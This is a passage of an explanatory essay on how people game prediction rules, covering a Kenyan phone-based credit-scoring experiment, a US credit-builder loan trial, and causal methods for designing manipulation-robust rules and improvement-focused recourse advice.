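The term −ab makes practising and contributing easier to do together, perhaps because people who are practising anyway find it easier to contribute. The person gains b from the higher score, and the best choice is a = 0.5 and b = 1.25. If each unit of practice adds one unit of skill, skill rises by 0.5. The score's dependence on contributions is still spurious, because raising Z alone would not change Y.

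### Phone use in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that set credit limits partly from how people use their phones. Borrowers have learned to exploit this. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested whether a scoring rule can account for such behaviour in advance.

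The researchers recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi. Each participant answered a survey and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid small weekly rewards instead. In some weeks the rewards did not depend on behaviour, and in others the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Later, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use made them look like high earners, or like people with some other characteristic.

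Participants changed their phone use in response to what the app paid for. An extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, although this estimate is imprecise. An extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Paying for missed incoming calls also made participants send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. Some people found it much easier to adapt than others.

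These differences between people are what make gaming harmful to predictions. If everyone's score rose by the same amount, the lender could subtract it. Suppose the ideal payment to each person equals x, a natural behaviour with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rule pays β for each unit of observed behaviour. Half of the people never change their behaviour, and the other half raise it by 2β. A standard rule, fitted to unrewarded behaviour, sets β = 1. Half of the payments are then too high by 2. Subtracting the average excess leaves every payment wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1, no better than paying everyone the same. In general, after this correction, the error is

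(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The best choice is β ≈ 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. If nobody games this rule, its error is 0.17, compared with 0 for the standard rule.

Björkegren and colleagues applied the same principle to several behaviours. They used the random rewards to estimate how easily people could change each behaviour, then chose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to them. The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents per outgoing text, and added 0.07 cents per incoming text. Their robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.11 cents, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

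They then randomly assigned participants to the two kinds of rule and to seeing or not seeing the formula. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in the weekly payments, across all the characteristics:

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error without gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

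Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule's error when disclosed was 9.3% higher than that of the standard rule when kept secret. Neither rule predicted well, since the average payment was under $4. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants who did not see the formula were poor at guessing it. They were told only that the app rewarded people who looked like high earners. On average, they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though neither change was statistically significant. But the formula may not stay secret, and retraining on gamed data can fail. In one of the researchers' simulations, a standard rule alternated between relying heavily on an easily changed behaviour and almost ignoring it, and made bad decisions each time.

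The experiment provides good evidence that people change features to raise a score. The researchers did not test whether the target changed too; they compared payments with characteristics recorded in the initial survey. Nobody would expect a week of extra phone calls to raise a person's income, so it is reasonable to call the response gaming. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), states that its model leaves out behaviours that affect the target, such as studying for a test.

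A robust rule can therefore still have spurious dependencies. It may give a large weight to owning an expensive phone because few people can afford to change phones. It may also give too little weight to a cause that people can change easily, even though rewarding that change would help both borrowers and lenders. Saving could be such a cause. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for larger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile money accounts. They may start saving to raise a score, but the savings can also help them repay.

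### Loans meant to build credit

A trial in the United States came closer to measuring the target itself. It tested a credit-builder loan, in which the borrower usually makes the monthly payments first and receives the money at the end. The loan is meant mainly to put a record of regular payments on the borrower's credit file.

The trial involved 1,531 members of a credit union, according to RISMedia's *CFPB Study Shows Financial Product Could Help Consumers Build Credit* (2020). The researchers varied how easy it was to get the loan. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product and Credit Counseling* reports that about 30% of those offered the loan through the usual application process took it, compared with 12% of those who first had to complete online financial education. Credit reports after 6, 12 and 18 months showed that the offer had not raised the average credit score or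 made people more likely to have a score.

The average concealed opposite effects on people with and without existing loans. RISMedia reports that opening a credit-builder loan increased the likelihood of having a credit score by 24% among people without an existing loan, and that their scores rose by 60 points more than those of people with existing debt. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (2022) attributes the negative effects to people falling behind on loans they already had. An earlier version suggests that even a modest extra monthly payment was too much for many of them.

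For borrowers with existing loans, trying to build credit made actual repayment worse, so the effect was neither gaming nor improvement. The gain for people without loans is harder to interpret. A credit bureau needs some record before it can calculate a score, so a new score may mean only that the bureau now has a record. It does not show that these people would repay a later loan more often than before.

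The trial also cannot isolate the effect of a higher score. A higher score can bring a lower interest rate, which makes a loan easier to repay. To measure that effect, a lender could give randomly chosen borrowers the terms that normally go with a higher score, without asking them to take out another loan first.

The people who chose the loan later saw their scores improve relative to those who declined it. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* attributes this to selection, because people whose scores were going to improve were more likely to take the loan. A model could therefore predict scores better by using whether someone took the loan as a feature, even though offering the loan to everyone would not raise the average score.

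### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that any algorithm that can reliably design a rule that encourages improvement must also solve a causal inference problem. A lender who used such an algorithm to avoid these trials would therefore still face that problem.

Suppose an algorithm receives data on a set of variables and the cost of changing each one. It always returns a rule that leads to improvement in the chosen target, or reports that no such rule exists. Suppose also that we know which variables have a direct causal link, but not the direction of each arrow. We can then use the algorithm to find the directions:

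1. Choose two linked variables, A and B.
2. Make B the target, and set the costs so that people can afford to change only A.
3. Ask the algorithm for a rule that leads people to raise B.
4. If it returns a rule, A affects B. If it reports that none exists, B affects A.
5. Repeat this for every link.

Step 4 works because changing an effect does not change its cause. An indirect route from A back to B is also ruled out, because it would make the causal graph circular, which the theorem does not allow.

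The theorem assumes that changing a cause in a suitable way can always raise the average value of its effect. This holds in many common models, but it fails if Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and averages zero, because changing X then changes the spread of Y but not its average.

Data from a single population generally cannot determine these causal directions, so the algorithm would need information from elsewhere. In the income and phone example, rewarding people for buying better phones raises repayment in only one of the two worlds, and no algorithm can determine from the lender's records alone which world is the real one.

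Good incentives are still possible despite this result. Miller and colleagues say it is not a hardness result, since experiments and other causal methods can supply the missing information. It also concerns an algorithm that works for every problem of this kind, so a lender could still find a good rule for one problem by luck, or because gaming and improvement happen to be easier to do together.

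### Advice that changes the score or the outcome

The same problem arises when a lender gives a rejected applicant recourse, which is advice on what to change to be approved. The explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed give the nearest set of feature values that the model would accept, and treat the features that aren't changed as fixed. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) instead looks for the easiest action, and uses a causal model to work out how it would affect the applicant's other features. With a full causal model, the method infers the applicant's unrecorded circumstances from the recorded features, changes the features that the action sets directly, and recalculates everything that depends on them.

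The earlier applicant scores 47, and the cut-off is 50. An address outside the district adds 3 points, and each £1,000 of debt paid off adds 0.75. We assume that a score of 50 normally means an 80% chance of repayment and that each point is worth 2 percentage points, so this applicant's chance is 74%. We also assume that debt has the effect on repayment that the score implies, and that moving costs £1,000.

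| Action | Score afterwards | Actual chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 74% |
| Move, borrowing the £1,000 | 49.25 | 72.5% |
| Move, paying the £1,000 in cash | 50 | 74% |
| Pay off £4,000 of debt | 50 | 80% |

A nearest-input explanation might be that a different address would be enough for approval. If the applicant borrowed to move, the extra debt would lower the score and the lender would refuse again. Causal recourse accounts for this effect, so the recommended action is to pay for the move in cash, which is cheaper than paying off £4,000 of debt. The lender then approves the loan, but the applicant is no more likely to repay it. If the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, it loses 0.3 on average by approving such an applicant.

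König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, change the requirement. They look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ,

where Y = 1 means the good outcome, x is what the lender knows about the applicant, and γ is the required probability. If γ is 80%, moving no longer qualifies and paying off debt does.

König and colleagues argue that this is better for both sides. If a lender promises to honour advice that does not improve repayment, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, applicants may spend money on a change that the next version of the model ignores. Removing every feature that people can game could discard good predictors, so König and colleagues change the advice rather than the model.

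Improvement does not guarantee approval in every case. For models that predict accurately after the action, König and colleagues prove that the chance of approval is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t),

where t is the probability of repayment that the lender requires. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 90%. For our lender, which requires 80%, the same γ guarantees only a 75% chance of approval. The average predicted probability after the action is 0.95, which is possible if three-quarters of applicants get a prediction of 1 and the rest get exactly 0.8, just failing to exceed the cut-off. Advice for a strict lender therefore needs a large safety margin.

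They tested the method on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. Because they had written the causal models, they could check whether an action changed the outcome. In three datasets, people could raise their scores by changing an effect of the target. In those three, the nearest-input explanations and causal recourse almost never led to improvement, while the new method reliably did. In one of them, about programming skill, the older methods advised people only to adjust their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more contributions, while the new method advised them to get a degree or more experience.

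In the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause. Causal recourse led to improvement there too, but only about half the time, because it aimed for a predicted probability of just over 50%.

The researchers also trained other models of similar accuracy on the same data. These models often rejected people who had followed the older kinds of advice, which is another consequence of underspecification, but nearly always accepted those who had followed the new kind. The new advice was harder to follow, since earning a degree takes far more effort than improving a GitHub profile.

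Someone who wants to challenge a decision may need different information. König and colleagues imagine a person who is turned away from an event because a model uses a spurious association with their country of origin to predict a high risk of Covid. Getting vaccinated might lower the person's actual risk, but advice to do so would hide their grounds for complaint. König and colleagues recommend also showing such people what the prediction would have been with another country of origin. They add that gaming a model is not always wrong, since some models perform morally questionable tasks.

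*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) considers what happens when the lender retrains its model after people respond. It represents an action's effects on the features and on the target separately. In the lender's case, moving changes the features but not repayment. One version of the paper's method finds the easiest action that raises the predicted score by a set amount. That action need not raise repayment, unless the model gives weight only to features that people can change to become more likely to repay.

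### Unknown graphs, expensive trials and individual effects

All these methods depend on causal knowledge that lenders rarely have. König and colleagues acknowledge that complete causal models are seldom available, and their experiments assume the causal model is correct. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) says that research on how people respond to decision rules is still far from usable in real social settings.

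Partial causal knowledge can be enough for some advice. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of causal recourse that needs the graph but not the equations behind it. The method estimates the average effect of an action among people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect. It can also require the expected score to exceed the cut-off by a chosen number of standard deviations. If the standard deviation in our example is 1 point, a margin of one standard deviation raises the debt to pay off from £4,000 to about £5,300.

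König and colleagues offer a similar version for improvement, but it assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both the features and the target. Family wealth could be such a variable. If wealthier people borrow less and also repay more reliably, the records will exaggerate the benefit of paying off debt. A safety margin helps only with the kind of uncertainty it allows for, and it does not correct for a missing common cause.

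A randomised trial of one action does not require a complete causal graph. A lender or charity could pay off £4,000 of debt for a random half of a group of volunteers and compare how the two halves repay a later loan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repayment rate from 74% to 80%, it would need about 770 people in each half. The payments alone would cost about £3 million.

Randomly varying an offer is cheaper and leaves people free to refuse, but it provides less information. In the credit-builder trial, the easier application process raised take-up by only 18 percentage points. If taking up the offer had an effect of 6 points, the groups would differ by only about 1 point. Detecting that difference would require roughly 25,000 people in each group, so the lack of an average effect among the trial's 1,531 people does not rule out a modest one. The researchers would also have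 to assume that the online education had no effect of its own.

Some interventions would be unethical, such as randomly taking away people's savings to see whether they default. Researchers can often test the opposite change by giving money or help to people who want it, although losing savings may have a different effect from gaining them.

Surveys can replace part of an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different kinds of phone use. The costs of changing behaviour implied by these predictions were too low, but they correlated at 0.75 with the experimental estimates. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), Björkegren and colleagues used costs from another survey to design a rule for predicting income. Their model predicted that this rule would achieve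 about 80% of the error reduction possible with the experimental costs, but there was no gain for predicting intelligence. These surveys measure how easily people can change a behaviour, not whether changing it affects the target.

Even a perfect trial gives only average effects. Suppose that paying off debt raises the repayment rate from 74% to 80%. It might stop 6 people in every 100 from defaulting and make no difference to the rest. Or it might prevent all 26 defaults and cause 20 other people to default, perhaps because they used up savings they needed later. The trial's results would be the same either way, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the debt.

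A full causal model can estimate the effect for one applicant, but two models that predict the same result for every trial can give different estimates for that person. König and colleagues suggest presenting recourse as a probability within a stated group. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that paying off £4,000 raised the repayment rate from 74% to 80% among people with similar records, but not that it would prevent this applicant from defaulting.
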